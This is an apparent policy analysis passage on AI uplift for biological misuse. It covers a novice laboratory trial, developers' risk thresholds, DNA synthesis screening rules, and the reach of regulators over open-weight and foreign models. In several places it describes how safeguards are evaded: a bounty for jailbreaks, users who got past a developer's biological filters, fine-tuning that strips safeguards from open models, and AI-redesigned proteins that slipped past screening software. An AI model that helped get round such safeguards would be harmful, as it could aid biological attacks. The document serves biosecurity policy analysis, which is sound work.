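The blog post *Novice Uplift?* objects that the multiple obscures how low the scores were, about 5% without AI and 17% with it. Novices with AI still got most answers wrong. But a gain of 12 percentage points is large for people with no training, and it probably understates what the models could have contributed. Zhang and colleagues found that the models often did better alone than novices did using them. Some of that gap should close as people learn to use AI, even if the models stop improving.

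### The laboratory trial

The best evidence on physical laboratory work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The study had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The few earlier laboratory studies were short or had ten participants or fewer. The research nonprofit Active Site ran the study in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025, with some funding from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

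A statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI, then 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff taught them safety and told them what to achieve, but did not teach them techniques or explain how to do the tasks. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

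The participants worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they made cannot reproduce by itself, so the work was safe. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the results for each task.

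| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Keeping cells alive (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five people completed the core sequence without AI and four completed it with AI. A difference of one person shows very little, and the data are consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

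The trial was too small because the work was harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

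After the trial had ended, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI would multiply a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI therefore probably helps somewhat, but it might lower the chance of success, and it is unlikely to triple it. In the same model, the estimated uplift for the sequence of three core tasks was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. That is much lower than the figure of almost 2.9 that comes from compounding the 1.42 uplift across the three tasks.

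There are other signs that AI helped. People with AI succeeded at keeping cells alive about six days sooner than people without it, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps. A real attacker does not have to stop after eight weeks, so somebody who gets further in that time might eventually finish.

So the trial is decent evidence against a huge effect from mid-2025 models on novices, but it does not rule out an effect big enough to worry about. One of its authors, writing for METR (2026), reports that the result surprised most of the experts and professional forecasters who had made predictions, and that several people lowered their estimates of the risk, rightly. The trial was still not a worst case, though Hong and colleagues made some choices that favoured the AI group. The models had no filters to block dangerous answers, whereas a criminal using a commercial chatbot would have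 to get around such filters. Both groups also received a working laboratory and materials, so the trial did not test how hard it is to obtain those or to release anything.

No published laboratory trial appears to have repeated the experiment with 2026 models, though Active Site intends to. For now, the only direct measurement of how much AI helps at the laboratory stage comes from models more than a year old.

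### Is practical skill the barrier?

Sceptics think the trial supports their long-standing argument that making a pathogen depends on skills nobody can learn from text. Michael Imperiale, a virologist quoted by Hindustan Times, says that releasing a deadly agent is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. A scientist has to know why an experiment failed and how to fix the next one. Some of the trial's results fit this view. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show what good technique looks like. People who used AI more were no better at keeping cells alive, and the AI group came to see AI as less useful over the eight weeks.

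Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) offer a different explanation in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They work with SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit that developed the virology test, and reanalysed the trial with researchers from RAND. They read the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models from the DNA task, where AI seemed to make no difference. Part of that task requires no manual skill, only choosing the right components and method.

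The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials as having chosen correctly. But many had ordered several components and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded. The models had frequently given bad advice, so people failed before their technique could affect the result.

This weakens the sceptics' case, but it doesn't show that better advice would have helped dramatically. If all 60 had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group would have finished the task, or 32%, against 18% with the internet alone. That ratio of about 1.8 is probably an overestimate, because those who chose correctly may have been more careful workers to begin with.

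Rodriguez and colleagues add that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. If so, the trial result is already out of date in an important respect. Only another trial can show how much, if at all, these improvements help a beginner in the laboratory.

Other SecureBio scientists think the idea of a skill barrier is too crude. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) distinguish routine techniques, which a person can learn in days or weeks, from the judgement needed to diagnose an unfamiliar failure, which takes years to develop. They argue that the simplest forms of misuse need only the routine techniques. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, so plenty of people already know these techniques.

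The trial partly supports both sides. Basic skills are easier to learn than the sceptics suggest, but nearly all beginners still fail to complete a series of moderately difficult tasks. More than half of the participants without AI kept cells alive, which the researchers had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher. But only about 6% of all participants completed the core sequence in eight weeks, even though they were given a laboratory.

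### People who already have training

Trained biologists can make better use of AI's help because they can recognise a wrong answer, ask a better question and carry out good advice. In OpenAI's 2024 study, AI raised the accuracy of experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and students' by 0.25, though neither gain was statistically significant. In a 2026 planning test by Anthropic, PhD-level biologists who used its models scored 0.64 on average, against 0.37 for those who used only the internet, but none of the plans was fully workable.

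The most serious gap in the evidence is that no one seems to have published a laboratory trial of trained people. METR explains that experts are harder to recruit than novices, and that success is harder to define when the work is new. Such a trial would also need stricter oversight, because a study that showed experts how to do something dangerous would be a hazard.

A group with training and money is a real threat. The Aum Shinrikyo cult tried biological agents and failed. It then released sarin, a chemical weapon, on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands (The Irish Times, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). An adviser that could have identified the cult's mistakes with biological agents might have helped it more than it would have helped any number of untrained people.

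Specialised design tools also matter most for people with training. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to write complete genomes, and that 16 of the designs became working viruses that infect bacteria. These viruses do not infect people, and skilled scientists had to build and test them. But the work shows that AI can now help design viruses as well as provide instructions. Relatively small models can do this, so a law that covers only the models trained with the most computation could miss them.

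Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, thinks chatbots have had a fairly limited effect on the risk so far but that specialised biology models could change this, according to the Greek news site enikos.gr's summary of a New York Times analysis. The trial's results are consistent with his view, although it did not test design tools.

### What the developers have concluded

AI developers have been more worried than the trial alone would justify. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it treated the model as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry and added safeguards, although it said it lacked definitive evidence that the model could enable a novice to cause severe biological harm. OpenAI later gave the GPT-5.6 models the same rating, according to Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots into coughing up bioweapon*.

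Anthropic had applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 earlier in 2025. Zhang and colleagues write that it did so partly because its own trials had shown that AI made novices notably better at planning how to acquire a biological weapon. Those trials had only about eight to ten participants.

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. CB-1 covers help with known types of weapon, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. In the June 2026 system card (the technical report that accompanies a release) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. Both statements can be true, because a well-resourced group could get a lot of help and still be unable to make a novel weapon, though it could do terrible harm with a known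 type.

These designations don't contradict the trial, because a company can rate a model "High" without having shown that it is dangerous. METR explains that companies used to rule out serious risk by showing that their models did worse than experts on biology tests. Once the models overtook the experts, the tests could no longer provide that reassurance, and nothing equally quick has replaced them. A "High" rating can therefore mean that a company can no longer show that its model is safe.

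Each company makes these judgements about its own models. It chooses the thresholds, runs or commissions the tests, and decides what the results mean. It has a commercial reason to set the thresholds high, since safeguards cost money and frustrate legitimate scientists. But it may also gain publicity from announcing that its model is powerful enough to be dangerous, and outsiders can't easily tell which motive is stronger. Because thresholds differ between companies, nobody can use the ratings to compare different companies' models.

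### Precaution, testing or approval

Weak evidence of uplift can still justify precautions if the possible harm is large enough. Suppose, for illustration, that without AI there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that a novice causes a pandemic that does $10 trillion of damage, for an expected loss of $1 billion a year. If AI multiplied the chance by 1.42, the expected loss would rise by $420 million a year. It would rise by $1.6 billion at the top of the trial's interval and fall by $260 million at the bottom. The trial measured single laboratory tasks, so none of these figures is an estimate of the real risk. But a small trial's failure to detect an effect is not a good reason to assume the effect is zero when deciding how much to spend on safeguards.

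That is a good argument for the precautions developers already take voluntarily, and for making them compulsory. The Irish Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind block suspicious questions, monitor accounts and vet people who want access to advanced capabilities. METR advises companies to develop such safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, because good filters take months to build and early use reveals where they wrongly block honest scientists. A legal duty would mainly affect companies tempted to skip this work.

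More testing is even easier to justify. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, far less than the sums in the example or the cost of training a frontier model. METR thinks skilled staff are scarcer than money, and proposes large trials about twice a year to check whether the quick tests still predict anything useful. A government could pay for these trials. Britain has just set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million promised by OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times. The classified test under Trump's June order will not replace such trials, because it measures only hacking skill.

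This evidence makes pre-deployment approval harder to justify. A regulator would need to know how much uplift is too much, and Hong and colleagues note that experts have not agreed on what counts as meaningful uplift for novices. It would also need results quickly, but the whole project, including the eight-week trial, took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out during the trial. A regulator with 30 days to decide would have to rely on knowledge tests, which led experts to overestimate uplift in the laboratory. A regulator that refused every model that might help a novice would probably have blocked most of the leading models released since mid-2025, along with whatever they have contributed to medicine.

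A regulator could instead approve models on condition that their safeguards work. This is more practical because the regulator would not have to estimate uplift precisely, only find out how easily a determined user can get past the safeguards, which testers can examine in days or weeks. But if the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can strengthen the safeguards after release, so regular testing and a power to order improvements might achieve nearly as much with less delay. METR makes the same distinction in its advice on trials. A few months of somewhat higher risk may be tolerable while researchers gather evidence, provided that misuse is unlikely and the company can still change course. Once people have downloaded a model's parameters, the company can no longer do so, and any judgement about biological risk has to come before release.

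## Where biological misuse can be stopped, and which agency would do it

An attacker who gets good advice from an AI model still needs a pathogen, somewhere to work on it and a way to release it. The government can intervene at each of these steps as well as at the model. The criminal ban on biological weapons applies to everyone at every step, but no other single law does. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), oversight depends on the type of experiment and the organism, and combines federal law with guidance and self-regulation. The table lists the main rules besides the ban.

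| Where | Main rule | Who enforces it | Does it bind people without federal funding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model and its user accounts | No federal rule, only developers' own policies | Developers | No |
| Supplier of synthetic DNA | Screening policy of November 2026 | Agencies that fund research, with testing by NIST | No |
| Holder of a listed pathogen | Federal Select Agent Program | Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and Agriculture Department | Yes |
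| Laboratory or contract service | High-risk research policy of July 2026 | Agencies that fund research | Mostly no |
| Public health detection | State laws on reporting diseases | State and local health departments | Yes |

### The model and its users

No federal law requires an AI developer to refuse dangerous biological questions, check who is asking them or report a suspicious user. The leading developers do much of this voluntarily, and some pay outsiders to find weaknesses in their safeguards. The Congressional Research Service notes that OpenAI's latest competition offers up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak of ChatGPT's biological safeguards.

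In September 2026, Anthropic reported that some users had evaded its biological safeguards, including those meant to keep people in certain regions from using its models. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic did not claim that they intended harm, but a terrorist might have got past the same safeguards. Strict filters could also block legitimate research, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask the same question, and the developer has little besides the conversation and the account details to tell them apart.

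### People who hold dangerous pathogens

The strictest rules apply to people who possess the most dangerous known pathogens. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, a laboratory must register with the government before holding any of several dozen listed agents and toxins, such as the Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium. The CDC runs the program with the Agriculture Department, which covers threats to crops and livestock. Their inspectors visit laboratories, and the FBI checks the background of everyone who will have access. A laboratory must get approval before it transfers an agent and must report any theft or loss. The rules apply to private companies as well as universities, regardless of who funds the work.

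The programme's main weakness is that it relies on a list, so someone working with a dangerous organism that isn't on it doesn't have to register. The programme also depends on the honesty of the people it approves. The anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 people and killed five, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist with authorised access at an Army laboratory, though some experts doubt the evidence. Congress tightened the rules the following year, but background checks can't reliably predict what someone will do later.

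The criminal ban is broader. The Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989 made it a crime, punishable by up to life in prison, to develop, produce, acquire or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon. The ban also covers unlisted organisms, attempts and conspiracies. In 2001 Congress added a separate offence for having an agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose justifies, so prosecutors don't always have to prove a plan to attack. The Justice Department can also ask a court to stop preparations. But the FBI has to find out about the plot first, and the ban does not require AI developers or DNA suppliers to report it.

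### Suppliers of synthetic DNA

Scientists can also have genetic material made to order. Usually they send a sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it, though some laboratories make it themselves with benchtop machines. According to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, a supplier screens an order by comparing the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins and looking into the customer, then fills, delays or refuses the order.

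Private screening began after scientists made poliovirus chemically in 2002, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). Many suppliers now follow a protocol from the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body. Gammack, who heads one such supplier, explains in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that companies that screen pay for the checks and sometimes turn away revenue, while a company that skips them may win the order. This is the problem in Shavell's model of liability, in which a company that won't bear the full cost of a disaster spends too little on preventing it. The risk of losing orders also gives suppliers that screen a commercial reason to want a law that makes their competitors screen too.

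Federal policy has so far worked through research grants. OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which the White House science office published under President Biden's order on AI, encouraged suppliers to screen. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that scientists with federal life sciences funding had to buy from suppliers that followed the framework. Funding agencies were due to start applying that condition on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, President Trump ordered that the framework be revised or replaced.

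The replacement policy came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The nonprofit, which works on nuclear and biological threats, considers the new policy much stronger than the old one.

- **Suppliers.** Federal grantees must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers, which must verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
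- **Testing.** Suppliers must use screening systems that NIST, the technical standards agency, has verified. NIST will also test suppliers with staged orders instead of taking their word.
- **Machines.** A new benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- **Penalties.** A grantee that breaks the rules can lose its funding at once and stay ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The government can also use the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding it, which lets insiders sue on its behalf and keep a share of the money.

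The policy doesn't take full effect until October 2027, and even then it won't require every supplier to screen orders. A company that sells only to private customers can ignore it, and one that also sells to grantees may screen only the grantees' orders. The policy is supposed to encourage screening of all orders, but NTI finds no mechanism for doing so. A later president could also rewrite the policy.

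*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that biosecurity experts interviewed by *Science* gave the policy qualified praise. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed it as a start but thought some key wording was vague. He hopes suppliers will choose to screen everybody, which would make things harder for a skilled person working alone. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the rules for machines cover only new ones. Manufacturers may offer to buy back or exchange the many machines already in use, but they don't have to.

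### The bills and the AI leaders' letter

Congress could close the gap for private customers. According to ARI (2026), Representative Anna Eshoo and Senator Ed Markey first proposed mandatory screening in the Securing Gene Synthesis Act. The main Senate bill now is S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Republican Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026 and is working on with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* explains that the bill would require the Commerce Department to make every gene synthesis provider screen orders and customers. The bill would also set up a place at NIST to test biosecurity tools, and order a review of all federal biosecurity powers with a plan to fill the gaps.

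Fleetwood reports in *Congress Introduces Bill to Federally Control DNA Used to Create Pandemic Pathogens* that the penalties would be up to $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for an organisation. He opposes the bill, partly because it would give officials authority over sequences that scientists need for vaccines but that could also be used for weapons. His concern has some basis, since the Commerce Secretary would decide which sequences to list and could extend the list. But screening is meant to check who is buying a sequence and why, so a vaccine laboratory with a good reason should still get its order, though perhaps a few days late.

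A bipartisan House bill, H.R. 10197, addresses the same problem. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two bills early in the next Congress, after both lapse in January. NTI's preferred version would cover resellers and makers of benchtop machines as well as DNA suppliers. The Commerce Department would have a year to issue binding rules and would review them every two years.

In June 2026, the leaders of the main AI companies signed an open letter asking Congress for such a law, with mandatory screening and record-keeping. The signatories included Altman, Amodei, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, Microsoft's AI chief Mustafa Suleyman, and executives of DNA suppliers. According to Quartz (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation and the Institute for Progress organised the letter. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* adds that the signatories want the same rules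 for every manufacturer.

The AI companies gave up very little by making the request because, as ChinaTalk observes, the burden of screening falls mainly on DNA suppliers. But DNA executives also signed the letter, and in the same month Anthropic proposed binding rules for frontier developers such as itself, alongside measures to help society withstand an attack. Both facts count against the cynical view that the letter was an attempt to direct regulators towards another industry.

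### Laboratories, contractors and detection

In July 2026 the White House issued a policy on what scientists may do with biological agents once they have them. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* explains that the policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", roughly work that could make an agent more harmful, with serious consequences for society. Earlier policies relied mostly on lists of pathogens, but this one can apply to any biological agent. A university that takes federal life sciences money must review all of its life sciences research, including some projects funded by others. A project that might fall under the ban can still get funding after further reviews, including one by an independent body.

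The policy's breadth closes the gap in the old lists but also makes the policy hard to apply. Even some scientists who want tighter rules fear that its vague wording will confuse researchers, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The policy also has little to do with AI models. It covers a plan to build a dangerous agent designed on a computer, but the Congressional Research Service notes that it does not prohibit purely computational research, including the development of biological design software, unless a country or other entity of concern is involved.

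A privately funded laboratory that works with unlisted organisms escapes most of these rules. So does a contract laboratory, which runs experiments for paying customers, because no general federal rule requires it to check its customers' identities. Automation could make this gap more important. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein, Hindustan Times reports. People still had to keep the laboratory running, but a customer of such a service needs less manual skill, and sceptics of AI's danger consider lack of skill the main obstacle to misuse.

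The government also does not reliably find laboratories that ignore the rules. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* reports that some unlicensed laboratories operated until somebody discovered them by accident. Border agents can seize suspicious biological material, but they have no standard procedure for identifying it.

If an attack succeeds, the public health system has to detect it. State laws require doctors and laboratories to report certain diseases, the CDC looks for pathogens in wastewater, and the Department of Homeland Security samples the air in some large cities. These measures work whether or not the attacker used AI, and most also help against natural outbreaks. Gronvall wants more spending on vaccines and hospital readiness for the same reason. But detection starts only after the release, when people may already be infecting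 others. After the anthrax letters, 32,000 people took preventive antibiotics and decontaminating postal buildings cost more than $200 million, even though anthrax hardly ever spreads between people.

### Why a biosecurity regulator might do more than an AI regulator

A biological design cannot infect anyone until somebody turns it into physical material, and DNA suppliers are one of the few places where many of the routes to misuse meet. A rule for suppliers works equally well whether the attacker used an American chatbot, a downloaded Chinese model, a small design tool or a textbook. A regulator of American frontier models could do something about the chatbot but little or nothing about the other three.

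Researchers have not settled how much AI helps attackers, but screening is worth having either way because it also protects against people who don't need AI. Officials can also measure whether screening works. NIST can send a supplier test orders and count how many the supplier catches, whereas an AI regulator would have to judge how much a model helps with an attack that nobody can ethically carry out.

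This argument assumes that suppliers screen well. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030. More than 80% of companies should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screened and 90% of those caught the sequence, an attacker who picked a supplier at random would fail 72% of the time. That is good protection against one attempt, but hardly enough for a pandemic pathogen. Attackers would succeed more often if they could find out which suppliers were careless, so Monrad and colleagues also want published information to leave that uncertain.

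NTI proposes going beyond screening and creating a national agency for bioscience and biotechnology. It argues that responsibility is scattered across several agencies, which leaves gaps in the oversight of research that could do harm as well as good. The new agency would be independent, cover human, animal and plant health, and coordinate with CAISI on risks from AI. NTI also wants 1% to 2% of federal investment in biotechnology to go to safety and security. That would be $150 million to $300 million of the $15 billion that a national commission recommended investing over five years.

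A body like this could notice when an attacker turned away by a DNA supplier goes to a contract laboratory instead. Nobody is clearly responsible for noticing that today. But NTI describes the body mainly as a policymaker and an "innovation hub", and doesn't spell out powers to inspect private laboratories or punish them. Without those powers, the agency might improve coordination but leave the existing gaps open. NTI's advice on screening relies on the Commerce Department and NIST, so screening, the most urgent reform, doesn't have to wait for a new institution.

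### What screening would miss

Some dangerous material never passes through a DNA supplier. In the FBI's account of the anthrax letters, the scientist responsible had access to a flask of anthrax and didn't need to order DNA. Dangerous organisms also exist in nature and in laboratory freezers, and Gronvall points out that scientists have many ways to alter DNA without making it from scratch. Screening DNA orders therefore has to work alongside controls on the people who hold pathogens.

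AI could weaken the screening. Most systems look for a resemblance to known threats, so they are less reliable against a sequence that AI has redesigned. In October 2025, researchers showed in computer tests that some redesigned proteins could get past the software, though they did not show that the designs would be dangerous. Screening companies distributed fixes before the study appeared. The episode shows that the software needs continual updates, so a law that required today's methods would become outdated. It also gives biosecurity officials a reason to know what the newest models can design.

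A customer could also try to avoid American rules by ordering DNA from a supplier in a country with weaker ones. About 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, according to ChinaTalk. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could still spread, because foreign companies would have to follow them to sell in the United States. Suppliers that don't want American customers would not be affected.

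Supporters of AI regulation can add that only rules for AI models can work before a plan takes shape. A supplier sees an order and a customer's name, and by then the attacker may have been preparing for months. An AI developer might have weeks of conversations in which the attacker explains what he wants and why. It can refuse to help at the first question and alert the police before he has bought anything. This helps against careless attackers, but much less against anyone who hides his purpose or runs a model on his own computer.

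### One attacker under two systems

A former laboratory technician who wants to start an epidemic might have a paid account with a commercial chatbot, rent laboratory space and get no federal money.

Suppose first that Congress has created an AI agency but has not required DNA suppliers to screen orders. The agency requires developers to monitor accounts and report users who seem to be planning an attack. The technician asks for help, the model refuses, and the developer's staff read the conversation and call the FBI. Agents reach him before he has bought anything. But if he persuades the chatbot that he is a student, or switches to an open-weight model, the agency may get no other chance to stop him. He can order and receive DNA from a supplier that sells only to private customers and doesn't screen.

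Now suppose Congress requires every supplier to screen orders but puts no duties on AI developers. The chatbot helps the technician with the whole plan and nobody notices. When he places his order, the supplier recognises the sequence and asks where he works and what the material is for. He has no good answer, so the supplier refuses the order and reports him, whichever model he used. But if he still has a key to his old employer's freezer, he doesn't need to place an order. The Select Agent Program should keep him away from listed pathogens, because the laboratory has to end a departing worker's access, but it doesn't cover unlisted ones.

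Whether an AI agency or DNA screening would stop more attackers depends on what attackers tend to do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker would use a commercial chatbot 60% of the time and that the agency's rules would catch him in half of those cases. The agency would then stop him 30% of the time. If he would order DNA 70% of the time and screening caught 80% of such orders, screening would stop him 56% of the time. Together, the two systems would stop him 69% of the time if they fail independently. A careful attacker would probably try to avoid both, so the true benefit of combining them would be smaller.

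On these numbers, adding screening to an AI agency would raise the share of cases stopped by 39 percentage points, while adding an AI agency to screening would raise it by 13. Screening would be less effective than the AI agency if attackers seldom bought DNA. If the technician bought it only 30% of the time, screening alone would stop him in 24% of cases, fewer than the AI agency would. Nobody has good data on these choices, but dependence on a single country's commercial chatbots seriously weakens the case for an AI agency, and this problem will get worse if downloadable models improve.

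For biological misuse, compulsory DNA screening is probably the better first step, and Congress could assign it to the Commerce Department without creating an agency. Congress could also give Commerce power over the safeguards on AI models, since NIST, which is part of the department, houses CAISI and will already be testing the DNA screeners. The immediate difficulty is money. Drew Endy, a Stanford biologist, told *Science* that NIST has a great deal to do in a short time without assured funding, and the November policy makes NIST's new duties "subject to the availability of funding". NTI wants Congress to give CAISI at least $8 million a year to develop safety standards for AI in biology.

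## Open-weight, foreign and small models that a US agency may not reach

DNA screening works no matter which AI model an attacker used, but rules for AI developers work only on models that a regulator can reach. To reach a model, a US regulator must be able to identify its developer, the developer must have a legal connection to the United States, and someone must still be able to withdraw access to the model.

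| Model | Known developer? | Legal connection to the US? | Can access be withdrawn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed US model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US open-weight model | Yes | Yes | Only before release |
| Chinese open-weight model | Yes | Weak, mainly through American hosts and users | Not after release |
| Stolen US model | Yes, but the thief may be unknown | Only through the original developer | No |

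### The four cases

A closed US model meets all three conditions, so an order to the developer can cut off every user, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June.

A regulator could order the developer of an American open-weight model to run more tests or withhold the parameters before release, but afterwards it could do little more than fine the company. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) add in *Beyond the Binary* that users can get around a published model's safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it further on their own examples).

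US policy has mostly left these models alone. *The open-weight paradox* notes that a Biden-era export rule of January 2025 controlled the parameters of certain closed models but excluded published parameters. The Trump administration's voluntary testing scheme reportedly doesn't cover open models either, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. There are good reasons to be lenient. A company can run an open model on its own computers without sending data to anybody, and Hugging Face used one, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, to help defend itself against OpenAI's agent. Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably push the rest of the world towards Chinese models without slowing China down.

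The developer of a Chinese open-weight model is usually well known, but it may have no American office or assets that a regulator could target. Its models are already widely used across the American economy, and much of that use is hard to track, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). A US regulator could still act against American companies that host the models. Lawfare describes a debate over sanctions and over making hosts liable, to which more than 230 technology companies and organisations have responded with a letter opposing broad restrictions. By mid-October, the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on its main trade blacklist for allegedly copying American models, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026). Even if it did, anyone who had already downloaded a model could keep using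 it.

In one respect, these models are easier to reach than American ones, because a tester can download them without asking permission. CAISI ran GLM-5.2, a model made by the Beijing company Z.ai, on servers CAISI controlled. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model answered sensitive biological questions much more often than American models did, and refused none of ten tasks that involved writing code to exploit software flaws. So a US body can at least learn how dangerous a Chinese open-weight model is and warn the people who need to prepare for it.

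Stolen weights are the worst case, because the thief gets the newest closed model immediately and has no reason to keep its safeguards. A regulator can do little except make theft harder by setting security standards for developers. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third of RAND's five security levels, at which a developer can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Companies may need help from American intelligence agencies to stop a foreign state.

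### How far open models trail closed ones

The benefit of a rule on closed American models depends on how soon an open model can do the same things. A May 2026 estimate in *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the research group Epoch AI, puts the average lag since January at four months. The estimate uses an index that combines many tests into one score. In October, Epoch put the lag in hacking skills alone at six to seven months.

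*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, also covers only hacking. Two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it only matched a model almost seven months older. AISI cautions that these results don't support conclusions about other skills, which would include biology.

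Other estimates are higher. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 trailed the best American models by about eight months overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't easily train for, and concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests suggest.

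The gap also differs between skills. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models in tests of one kind of programming, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far behind at hacking. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. The most serious kind of exploit lets an attacker run any code on the target. Kimi K3 produced none in 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average.

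### What a delay is worth

A rule on closed models delays attackers by roughly as long as open models lag behind. If a regulator makes American developers put strong safeguards on a dangerous capability, attackers will get the same capability without safeguards when an open model catches up. Based on the estimates above, that would be four to eight months later.

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who have early access to the best closed models. Suppose a new hacking capability would let attackers do $1 billion of damage a month until defenders fixed the flaws it exploits, which would take ten months. If attackers had the capability from the start, they would do $10 billion of damage. A four-month lag would reduce this to $6 billion, and an eight-month lag to $2 billion. If the fixes took only four months, a four-month lag would prevent all the damage.

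Defenders have to use the time well. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 could take security fixes for Firefox that the developers had published but not yet sent to users, and turn them into working attacks for about $1,000 each. So a fix that reaches users slowly may help attackers first. Biological defences take even longer. The government's new policy on DNA screening takes full effect nearly a year after its announcement, so a four-month delay that began on the day of the announcement would end well before then.

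Restrictions on closed models might also lengthen the lag. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. Developers can extract capabilities by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. They would find it harder to copy a capability that only a few trusted customers could use. But nobody knows how much longer the lag would be, and a single theft could eliminate it.

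### Compute thresholds and how they decay

A fixed threshold based on training computation also becomes less effective over time, because better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computation.

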